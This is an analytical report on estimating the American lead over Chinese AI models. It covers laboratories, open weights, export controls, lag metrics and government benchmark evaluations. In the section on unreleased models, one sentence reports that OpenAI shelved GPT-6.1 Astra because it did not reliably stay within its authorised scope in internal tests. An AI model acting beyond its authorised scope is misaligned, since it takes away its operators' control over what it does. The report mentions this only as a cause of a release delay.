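# The US lead over China in AI: how it is estimated, what open-weight models change, and whether research priorities matter

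## The laboratories, their models and the limits they work under

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2023, American companhave built every model at the measured frontier, which is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. Chinese companies have followed some months later, mostly with models that anyone can download. The gap has become a matter of state policy. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and covers AI risk, points out that the White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race".

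### How developers make and sell a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers set these numbers in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. This produces a base model, which contains a great deal of general knowledge but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it usable through worked examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, an automatic check scores the attempt, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. Nobody has to write out the right answer as long as the check can identify one. Reinforcement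 learning now takes a large share of some developers' compute, the processing capacity they use to train, test and run models. MiniMax, a start-up in Shanghai, plans to raise that share to 50%, according to 72news.ru's *Китайская MiniMax выпустила ИИ-модель M4 на 2,74 трлн параметров* (2026).

The Chinese start-up Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, gave a good example of the second stage in August 2026. Its GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The company changed only the post-training, using more practice environments, more varied tasks and more compute. The Interconnects newsletter article *GLM-5.3* (2026) calls the rise in scores "somewhat astounding". On some benchmarks, GLM-5.3 outscored the leading American models then on sale.

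A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Developers publish their own results each time they launch a model, and outside firms such as Artificial Analysis run many benchmarks and combine the scores into rankings.

*AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) defines inference as the stage at which a trained model responds to user requests. Inference needs chips, as training does, so a developer that is short of them has to divide its supply between training the next model and serving the current one. Most business customers use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers, and they pay by the token. In early December 2026, a million output tokens cost $3.10 from MiniMax's newest model and $40 from OpenAI's.

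Users can access a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. An open-weight model is one whose parameters others can download, run on their own machines and train further. The British financial firm Revolut, for instance, had 2,000 engineers programming with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on its own servers, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. The developer of an open-weight model may still withhold its training data or code, and may attach conditions to the download. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek released the weights of V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). Moonshot AI wrote its own licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, under which a company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a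 year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the model's name, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Zhipu dropped the MIT licence with GLM-5.3 and now requires a security review from providers with revenue above $10 billion.

### The developers and their money

Five American companies matter most here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Muse models, and Elon Musk's xAI (SpaceXAI in some recent reports) makes Grok. Google and Meta can draw on the profits of their advertising businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on customers and investors. In November 2026 Anthropic completed a stock market listing worth about $93.5 billion and sold about $26 billion more in shares privately to seven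 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026). The best American models are closed, and American open-weight models, including one Amazon released in 2026, are not at the frontier.

China's developers fall into two groups. The large technology firms pay for their models out of other businesses:

- **Alibaba**, an online retailer and cloud provider, makes the Qwen models. It also owns a chip designer, T-Head.
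- **ByteDance**, the owner of TikTok, makes the Doubao Seed models. It will invest up to $70 billion over the next three years to close the gap with American laboratories, according to City News Service's *ByteDance Poised to Release AI Agent Beyond Mobile Assistant*.
- **Tencent**, which runs the messaging service WeChat and a large games business, makes the Hy models. The News International's *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3* puts its latest capital expenditure, on everything and not only AI, at 52.8 billion yuan ($7.9 billion), up 176% in a year.
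- **Xiaomi**, a maker of phones and cars, has the MiMo models.

The start-ups have no such businesses to fund them and need outside money. DeepSeek is a partial exception because it grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early models. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, has relied on private investment, some of it from Alibaba. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported that in July 2026 both were seeking to go public and that Moonshot planned to list in Hong Kong.

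Zhipu and MiniMax are already publicly listed. Zhipu was founded in 2019 and has close ties to Tsinghua University in Beijing, where a research group released the first GLM model in 2021. It reportedly reached $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, largely by installing models on customers' own machines. According to Interconnects, scores on public rankings directly move Zhipu's share price, which gives the company a reason to care about them. MiniMax, which was founded in 2021 and first became known for its video generator Hailuo, has done worse on the stock market. Its shares had fallen by more than 90% by November 2026, then rose by as much as 48% in a day when testers liked its new model, M4.

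According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to December 2026

Chinese models drew little attention in the West before January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that cost less than comparable American ones. Investors feared that good AI might need fewer expensive chips, and the chip designer Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

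Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In April, DeepSeek previewed V4, claiming large gains in knowledge, reasoning and "agentic" work, meaning tasks of many steps done with little supervision. According to Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, became the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out in July and took third place on Artificial Analysis's ranking, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. By mid-September, newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had pushed it down to ninth, as ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported.

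In September, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, the smallest member of a new model family, and began sending it all requests for the larger V4-Pro. DeepSeek (2026) explained that outside tests showed the smaller model was better on performance, cost and speed, and that it would keep redirecting requests until V4.1-Pro was ready.

The American laboratories replaced most of their leading models in November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup compiled from the companies' announcements, dates new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to a stretch of ten days. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in the middle of it. Zhipu announced GLM-5.4 a week later, on 23 November, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化* (2026), and MiniMax unveiled M4 on 3 December. The main models in early December 2026 were these:

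| Developer | Model | Launch in 2026 | Weights in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Closed |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon | 10–18 November | Closed |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | Closed |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | September | Downloadable |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | Downloadable since early November |
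| Tencent | Hy4 | 4 November | Downloadable since 20 November |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 16 November | Closed |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-5.4 | 23 November | Promised, no date |
| MiniMax | M4 | 3 December | Promised within weeks |

The last column shows that Chinese laboratories differ in whether and when they release weights, so the usual contrast between open China and closed America is too simple. Moonshot and Tencent sold access first and released the weights about two weeks later. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026) reports the release of Hy4's weights. Zhipu and MiniMax say that they will publish theirs after safety work. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that Alibaba's flagship stays closed. Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips* reports the release of weights for a much smaller Qwen4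 model on 4 December. ByteDance launched Doubao Seed 2.1 in June through its own apps and its cloud API, and 杨 (2026), in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*, mentions no download.

None of these is likely to lead for long. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that on 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already talking about the company's next class of models.

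### Chips and other limits

US export controls limit China's access to the most advanced chips, and related American and Dutch restrictions cover the machines needed to make them and the fast memory that sits beside the processor. According to 72news.ru, new American rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 further restrict Chinese organisations' remote use of advanced computing and make it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad. 80,000 Hours puts US AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's.

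The shortage shapes how Chinese engineers design models. MiniMax named high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory, as its biggest constraint in developing M4. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) describes a model with 2.74 trillion parameters, divided into many specialised sub-networks so that it uses only 66 billion for any one token. MiniMax also shrank the cache that the model keeps during a long task, which stores intermediate results for every token already processed. It cut the cache to a quarter of its former size and moved most of what remained from high-bandwidth memory to ordinary solid-state drives. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 instead passes data through 28 of its layers twice, which gives more processing without more parameters to store.

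MiniMax says that M4 on a Huawei chip delivers three times the throughput of a Moonshot model on Nvidia's best chip. This does not prove that the Huawei chip is better, because the models and configurations were different, as ABC Color's *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA* (2026) points out. DeepSeek has firmer evidence that Chinese chips can serve customers. On 1 December it said that it was running V4.1-Flash on Huawei hardware for large numbers of real users, and it published the code, according to IT之家's *国产算力换挡提速*. Both cases concern inference, but Global Times, a state-run newspaper, says that Zhipu and DeepSeek have also trained certain models on Huawei chips. It does not say how those models compare with the companies' best.

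Training data is in short supply as well as chips. According to City News Service, ByteDance co-founder Zhang Yiming told his AI staff that the company's pre-training datasets were orders of magnitude smaller than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, more chips alone would not allow even a firm as rich as ByteDance to catch up.

People who follow these releases closely still disagree about how large the American lead is. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press in September that the gap between American and Chinese models was "narrow and fragile". MiniMax admits that M4 is well behind the best models outside China, and Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence expects the American lead to widen in 2027.

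Opinions differ on open weights too. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that they let Chinese laboratories enlist programmers all over the world to test and improve their models, while 80,000 Hours stresses how hard it is to make money from something that anyone can download for free. It is unclear how open weights affect the companies that release them, and whether they help those companies catch up. Another common claim is that Chinese laboratories work for near-term revenue while American ones can afford research that may take years to pay off. This may be wrong. Even if it is right, research priorities may not matter to the pace of progress, because a follower can often learn from what the leader has already found.

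## What it means to be months behind

A statement such as "China is seven months behind" can refer to a lag or to a catch-up time. The lag is the time since the leader first reached the follower's present level. The catch-up time is how long the follower will still need to reach the leader's present level, which nobody can know until the follower gets there. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls these the backward-looking and the forward-looking gap, and notes that people who quote "the gap" usually mean the lag.

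*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, measures the time on each benchmark between a closed model first passing a certain score and an open-weight model passing it too. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the same benchmark scores on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later. Those 4.3 months were DeepSeek's lag in January 2025 and also its catch-up time as of September 2024, though nobody could have known the catch-up time in September.

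Catch-up time, meaning how long open models take to match a level that closed models have reached, is hard to measure because open models have not yet matched some of those levels. Some will take a long while to match, and an average over the completed intervals leaves them out. The LessWrong analysis therefore assigns each completed interval to the open model's release date, which makes it a lag.

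### Turning points into months

Neither quantity is the same as a gap in points, which is the difference between two scores on one day. To turn points into months, one has to know how fast somebody is moving:

- lag = gap in points ÷ the leader's past speed
- catch-up time = gap in points ÷ the follower's future speed

Suppose the leader is 7 points ahead and has been gaining 14 points a year. It passed the follower's present level six months ago, so the lag is six months. If the follower also gains 14 points a year, it will reach the leader's present level in six months, so its catch-up time is six months too. If it gains only 10 points a year, the catch-up time is 8.4 months, although the current lag is still six.

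A measured lag predicts when China will match today's American models only if Chinese developers keep moving as fast as American ones did. This assumption is easy to overlook. 80,000 Hours reports that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months ago, then tells its audience to expect the dangers of today's most powerful American AI from China "about six months later".

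### A worked example

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines benchmark results into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150.

DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025. It scores 146.47 in Epoch's data as of 1 September 2026, the highest score for a Chinese model at the time of its release. No American record-holder has exactly that score, because the record jumps with new releases every few weeks or months. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record of 144.63 on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 raised it to 147.06 on 16 April. American models passed V3.2's level between those dates, so the lag was between 7.5 and 8 months. The range is this narrow only because the two American releases were 16 days apart.

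The alternative is to fit a straight line to the American records and find when it reached 146.47. Epoch's line, fitted to the record-setting models since September 2024, rises 14 points a year and reaches that score in early May 2025, which gives a lag of 6.9 months.

A quicker method is also available, which is to divide the gap in points by the yearly rate of progress. The leading American model on 1 December 2025 was Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.06, which is 6.6 points above V3.2. At 14 points a year, that gap is 5.6 months of progress.

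| Method | What it compares | Lag of DeepSeek-V3.2 on 1 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | V3.2's release with those of the American records just below and above it | 7.5 to 8 months |
| Fitted trend | V3.2's release with the day the trend line passed its score | 6.9 months |
| Points divided by speed | V3.2's score with that of the American leader on the same day | 5.6 months |

All three rows use the same scores, but their results differ by more than two months. This is partly because o3 came out about five weeks before the trend line reached its score, so counting from actual releases makes the lag longer. Gemini 3 Pro, however, was about 1.5 points below the line on the day DeepSeek released V3.2, so measuring from that model instead of the line takes about 1.3 months off the result.

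scaling01 prefers the fitted trend because it treats leader and follower alike and also shows whether the gap is growing. The drawback is that it depends on the choice of curve and can hide a sudden change of pace. For the plain question of how long ago American models reached a given level, the interval is closer to the facts, since it uses dates on which something actually happened. It is also more jumpy. Epoch's 90% interval for V3.2's score runs from 144.8 to 147.7. Moving V3.2 to the top of that range, and leaving every other score alone, would put it above o3-pro, a model that OpenAI released in June 2025. The lag would drop to between 3.8 and 5.7 months for a gain of 1.2 points. On the trend line, the whole 90% range corresponds to lags from 5.8 to 8.3 months.

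All the scores in such a calculation have to come from the same edition of the index. In an older edition, Epoch AI scored V3.2 at 144.60 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99. The gap is then 9.4 points instead of 6.6, and the shortcut gives eight months. The interval hardly changes, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also had slightly lower scores in that edition. But if V3.2's score came from the older edition and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from the newer one, V3.2 would be 0.03 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last American record below V3.2 would then be OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and the interval would become 8 to 11.5 months. Most of that would come from mixing the two editions.

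The estimated lag also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. When Epoch compares the two countries, it treats scores within one point as equal, so on the September data V3.2 counts as level with o3 despite scoring 0.6 points less. Epoch uses a different rule to compare open-weight and closed models, and that rule has a large effect. It found that the best open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, with an average gap of 8 points. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. Much of the difference comes from a lenient test for catching up. Epoch's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the statistical samples. If Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag would be six months.

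### Why the lag rises and falls between releases

The lag also depends on when it is measured. It grows by one month every month, whatever the leader does, until the follower releases a better model and the lag falls.

On 26 January 2026, V3.2 was still the best Chinese model on Epoch's index, and its lag had grown to between 9.4 and 9.9 months. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 the next day. It scored 148.22, between o3-pro and GPT-5, which cut the Chinese lag to between 5.7 and 7.6 months. Because correct figures from consecutive days can differ this much, Epoch AI calculates the lag for every day since 2023 and averages the results. The average is seven months, with a range from 4 to 14.

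Chinese developers may soon release flagships less often, which would make the peaks higher. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was due in November 2026 and could now slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. It also cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said the company's major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all access to computing power abroad.

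### A steady lag means equal speed

A lag that stays at seven months for years means that the follower is improving as fast as the leader did. Each month adds a month to the lag, and each point the follower gains subtracts the time the leader took to gain that point. The two cancel out when the speeds are equal. If the follower gains 12 points a year where the leader gained 14, the lag grows by about 1.7 months a year. To close the gap, the follower has to keep improving faster than the leader.

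A lag in months depends on how fast the leader was improving when it passed the follower's current level, which matters when the leader speeds up. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A seven-month lag meant a gap of 3.5 points at the old speed and means a gap of about 8 at the new one. While the leader accelerates, a follower can stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in points, until it speeds up in the same way.

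It is harder to say whether 8 points matter more than 3.5 in practice, because nobody has defined what a point is worth. Task length is easier to picture. It is the time a person would need for a task that a model completes half the time, and scaling01 estimates that it doubles about every four months for software tasks. At that rate, the leader can handle tasks about 3.4 times as long as it could seven months ago. If doubling took seven months, they would be only twice as long. The gap in capability depends on how fast models improve, so the same lag in 2023 and 2026 is not equally reassuring to Americans or equally discouraging to Chinese developers.

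### Forecasts of the catch-up time

Most published catch-up forecasts concern one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to hack alarmed the American government. Anthropic released it to a restricted group of users on 7 April 2026. scaling01 made a forecast in July, just after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Epoch had no score for Mythos Preview, so scaling01 converted Anthropic's own figures into an estimated score of about 161, compared with a preliminary 155.5 for Kimi K3.

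Kimi K3's lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months by the interval method and 6.1 months by the fitted trend. Mythos Preview did not affect the interval estimate, because adding a model that scored far above Kimi K3 does not change the date on which American models passed Kimi K3's score. It did affect the catch-up time. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview launched, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. The lag of about five months and the catch-up time of about eleven are consistent because they measure different things.

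Other forecasts are similar. In *China's Mythos Moment*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast on China and technology, the presenters report that a Zhipu co-founder promised a model on a par with Mythos before the end of 2026, and that the American think tank IAPS expects one in February 2027. The forecasters at Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the ECI by March 2027. Their earlier forecast for an open-source model at the level of Mythos, made in April, gives a better idea of the uncertainty. It had an average date of December 2026 and a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028.

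These forecasts assume that past conditions will continue. The trend lines scaling01 drew in July could not have accounted for the American rule on remote computing, which took effect on 19 November and threatens GLM-5.5's schedule.

### Models that the public cannot use

The figures so far are based on launch dates, so they describe the public frontier of released models. The internal frontier is the most capable model any laboratory has trained, whether or not outsiders can use it, and is much harder to date.

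Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the restricted launch, although scaling01 is not certain that it was the same version. The public had no comparable model until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos (trained on its outputs) and puts its score about one point lower. One could therefore say that American AI reached roughly this level in February, April or June. When a Chinese model reaches the same level, its measured lag will vary by up to three and a half months depending on the date chosen. Epoch's index in effect uses June for Anthropic, because it includes only models with enough public benchmark results and has no score for Mythos Preview.

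The Trump administration took Claude Fable offline that summer, as ChinaTalk recounts. This did not change the lag, which counts from the day the leader first reached a level, but it left Chinese models closer to the best that customers could still buy. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported. Unlike a withdrawn model, a shelved one never enters the public record, though the effect on that record may have been small in this case, as OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

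Many people conclude from such cases that the true American lead must be much longer than the published one. For the catch-up time this is reasonable, because a Chinese laboratory that wants to reach the internal frontier has further to go. For the lag it is mostly a mistake. A withheld model far above the Chinese level leaves the lag where it was, just as Mythos Preview did. What counts is how long the American laboratory held back the older model that China has now matched, and how long the Chinese laboratory held back its own:

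- lag between laboratories = lag between releases + American holding time − Chinese holding time

The American model to compare with V3.2 is therefore o3. Epoch's older table lists o3's publication date as 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and its release date as 16 April 2025. V3.2's lag behind o3 is 7.5 months counting from the release and 11.4 months counting from the announcement. The longer figure is probably too high, since OpenAI may well have improved the model between the two dates.

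A December 2026 ChinaTalk essay puts China six to seven months behind on public releases, then adds about two months for unreleased models, on the grounds that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. The two months are the writer's personal estimate. The figure is plausible, since it falls between no correction and the nearly four months that o3's announcement would suggest, but nobody has measured it.

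The historical evidence is thin and inconsistent. In *How useful is the information you get*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders recall that OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before its release and kept o1 secret for ten. Neither period is comparable with Mythos Preview's six weeks, because GPT-4 still needed post-training and the ten months for o1 are counted from the first reports of an early version called Q*. Buck and Anders also believe that competition now forces companies to release models fairly soon after they finish training and testing them. They estimate that working inside an AI company gives about two and a half months of foresight, but this figure is also a guess, and it covers safety methods and company affairs as well as models, so it is not independent support for ChinaTalk's two months.

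Even less is known about how long Chinese laboratories hold their models before release. scaling01 suspects that American laboratories test more thoroughly for safety and that this might add a month to the lead. But Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk that in 2023 Chinese companies held up releases for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. Correcting for those months would make the Chinese lag shorter, unless American laboratories were holding their models for just as long.

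## Estimates from independent test suites

Any correction for holding times starts from a measured lag, which depends on who tests the models and which tests they use. Most published figures come from four organisations that don't build frontier models: Epoch AI, the American and British governments' testing institutes, and the firm Artificial Analysis. Each has to combine many scores into one. There is no direct way to convert points on a mathematics test into points on a programming test, so every index depends on a choice about how to combine them.

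### How Epoch's index combines benchmarks

Epoch AI uses item response theory (IRT), a method from the study of exams. It estimates how able the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time, from the record of who got what right. In Epoch's version, as scaling01 explains it, each model has one unknown number, its capability. Each benchmark has two. Its difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and its slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. The predicted score is then:

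score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 150 but have slopes of 0.1 and 0.3, a model with a capability of 140 would score 27% on the first and 5% on the second. The steeper benchmark separates models with capabilities close to 150 very well, but it is almost useless for comparing models far above that level, which all score near 100%, or models far below it, which all score near zero.

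A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Anthropic uses the same method for its own index. On Anthropic's scale, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a difficulty of just under 130. Claude 3 Opus has a capability slightly below that, so its predicted score is a little under 50%, and its actual score was 50.4%.

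Models can be compared even if they were run on different tests, as long as other models were run on both sets, but the resulting scores are less certain. In Epoch's data to December 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 145.3, with an interval from 139.8 to 153.2. The bottom of that range is close to the score of DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, and the top is above the score of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

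The index also gives each model a single score, which can hide uneven abilities. A model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at hacking gets a middling score. Several Chinese models have had roughly that profile in American government tests.

### Epoch's figures for the two countries

Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month average lag covers releases up to December 2025. It excludes the first model from each country, LLaMA-65B and Baichuan1-7B, because they were probably not at the frontier. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Each day of that early period counts as much in the average as each later day, so the average describes the full three years better than it describes China's current lag.

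In the same data, no Chinese model had yet passed o3, which was released in April 2025. A Qwen3 model scored 145.26 in July 2025, and neither Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November nor DeepSeek-V3.2 in December scored higher. This apparent four-month standstill may partly reflect which scores Epoch had at the time, because V3.2 leads the earlier Chinese models in Epoch's September 2026 edition.

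A newer Epoch figure is available only secondhand. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November 2026, cites an Epoch estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The article does not include the scores or the method. GLM-5.3 came out in August and Opus 5.5 in September, so the figure cannot be the time between the two releases. It may be a difference in scores converted into months, in which case it would not be comparable with Epoch's seven-month average.

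For Kimi K3, scaling01 estimates a lag of about five months, based on a preliminary score from a handful of benchmarks. The lag was longer on one of them, Epoch's difficult mathematics test FrontierMath, where Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models for the US government. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded, in a report published on 1 May, that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5.

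CAISI also uses item response theory, but in a simpler form and on single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. The probability that a model solves a task is:

p = σ(θ − δ)

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. There is no slope. As a result, a given difference in capability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor on every task. CAISI fitted the formula to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models. It gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain.

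On the resulting scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April, scored 1260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times V4's (3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5). If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time, its odds are 9 to 1. V4's odds are then 9 ÷ 12.5 = 0.72 to 1, so it solves the task about 42% of the time.

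"Three times" is rounded. Later CAISI reports define the scale as ten times the odds for every 400 points, as in chess ratings. On that scale, the gap in odds is about 14-fold and V4's success rate is 39%. Each score also has a margin of 28 points either way, so the data are compatible with a gap of 11-fold to 18-fold.

CAISI ran nine benchmarks on V4:

| Domain | Benchmark | What the model does | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
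|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solves hard hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | Repairs faults in real programs | 81% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | Rewrites a program in another language | 78% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | Solves olympiad and research problems | 79% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | Answers graduate-level questions | 96% | 90% |
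| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Works out the rule behind a puzzle | 79% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solves school competition problems | 100% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Solves school competition problems | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Solves school competition problems | 99% | 96% |

All of these differences are smaller than 14-fold odds. Even on CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5's odds of success are only about five times V4's. The 14-fold figure describes a single task, while a benchmark mixes tasks both models solve with tasks neither can solve, which brings their scores closer together.

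Two of the nine are held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and has not released it, and it used a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that only a few outside parties may have seen. V4 did badly on both. It was 6 percentage points behind on GPQA Diamond but 34 behind on PortBench, which suggests that it had an advantage on questions that were already in circulation. That cannot be the whole explanation, because CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges, is public and has the widest gap of all. Like PortBench, it requires a model to work through many steps with tools, while GPQA Diamond only requires an answer.

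The same pattern appeared before PortBench was part of the suite. Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model to date when CAISI (2025) tested it. It scored 93% on the SMT mathematics problems, against GPT-5's 92%, but solved 40% of Cybench, an older set of hacking tasks, against GPT-5's 74%.

The size of the gap also depends on how the tests are weighted. A plain average of the nine percentages puts V4 14 points behind GPT-5.5. Averaging within each domain first, then across the five domains, puts it 20 points behind, because ARC-AGI-2 then counts as much as the three mathematics tests together, and those are the tests on which V4 is nearly level. CAISI does not average percentages this way, so the calculation is only a rough guide to how much weighting affects its result. Weighting by domain is defensible, since three tests of school mathematics should hardly count three times as much as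 one test of hacking. Someone who mainly wants a model for mathematics or science questions would still be right to expect a smaller gap.

### Whether CAISI's results can be trusted

CAISI has an interest in the results of its comparisons. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told the centre to study Chinese models, and the centre's announcement describes it as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. CAISI could favour American models through its choice of tests, weights and settings without falsifying anything.

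Outsiders also cannot check whether PortBench's tasks are representative or its scoring is sound, because the questions are secret to keep them out of training data. With only nine benchmarks, a few can greatly affect the average. If V4 had matched GPT-5.5 on just PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, it would have trailed by 10 points instead of 20 in the average across domains.

CAISI's methods address some of these objections. It committed to the test suite in advance, so it did not choose tests because V4 had done poorly on them. It also ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's own GPQA Diamond score, which rules out a badly installed model, the simplest explanation for a poor result.

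Neither answer is conclusive. CAISI already knew from its 2025 evaluation that DeepSeek's models were furthest behind in cyber and software engineering, so a suite with plenty of both was likely to produce a large gap, whatever the motive for choosing it, and a government has good reasons to care about hacking. Reproducing a GPQA score shows that the model could answer questions properly, but not that it was at its best in the agentic tests, where results also depend on the software that lets it use tools and on how many tokens it may use. CAISI gave every model the same basic agent software and token budgets, which is fair in one sense but may disadvantage a model that needs more tokens to reach the same answer, as scaling01 believes Kimi K3 does.

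The later evaluation of Zhipu's GLM-5.2 gives some reason to think that CAISI does not try to make Chinese models look bad. The mathematics tests used a special prompt from Zhipu, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10% lower.

Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, working outside the American government, found Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He published these estimates before GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. His private-test figure is close to CAISI's eight months for V4, which makes it hard to dismiss CAISI's estimate as a product of national interest. Because he found a smaller lag on public tests, CAISI would probably have found one too if its suite had included more of them.

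### Why GLM-5.2 seemed to be catching up

Two months after the V4 report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) placed Zhipu's model level with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, so the lag was about six months. The lag for V4 was eight months, so this looks like a quick gain.

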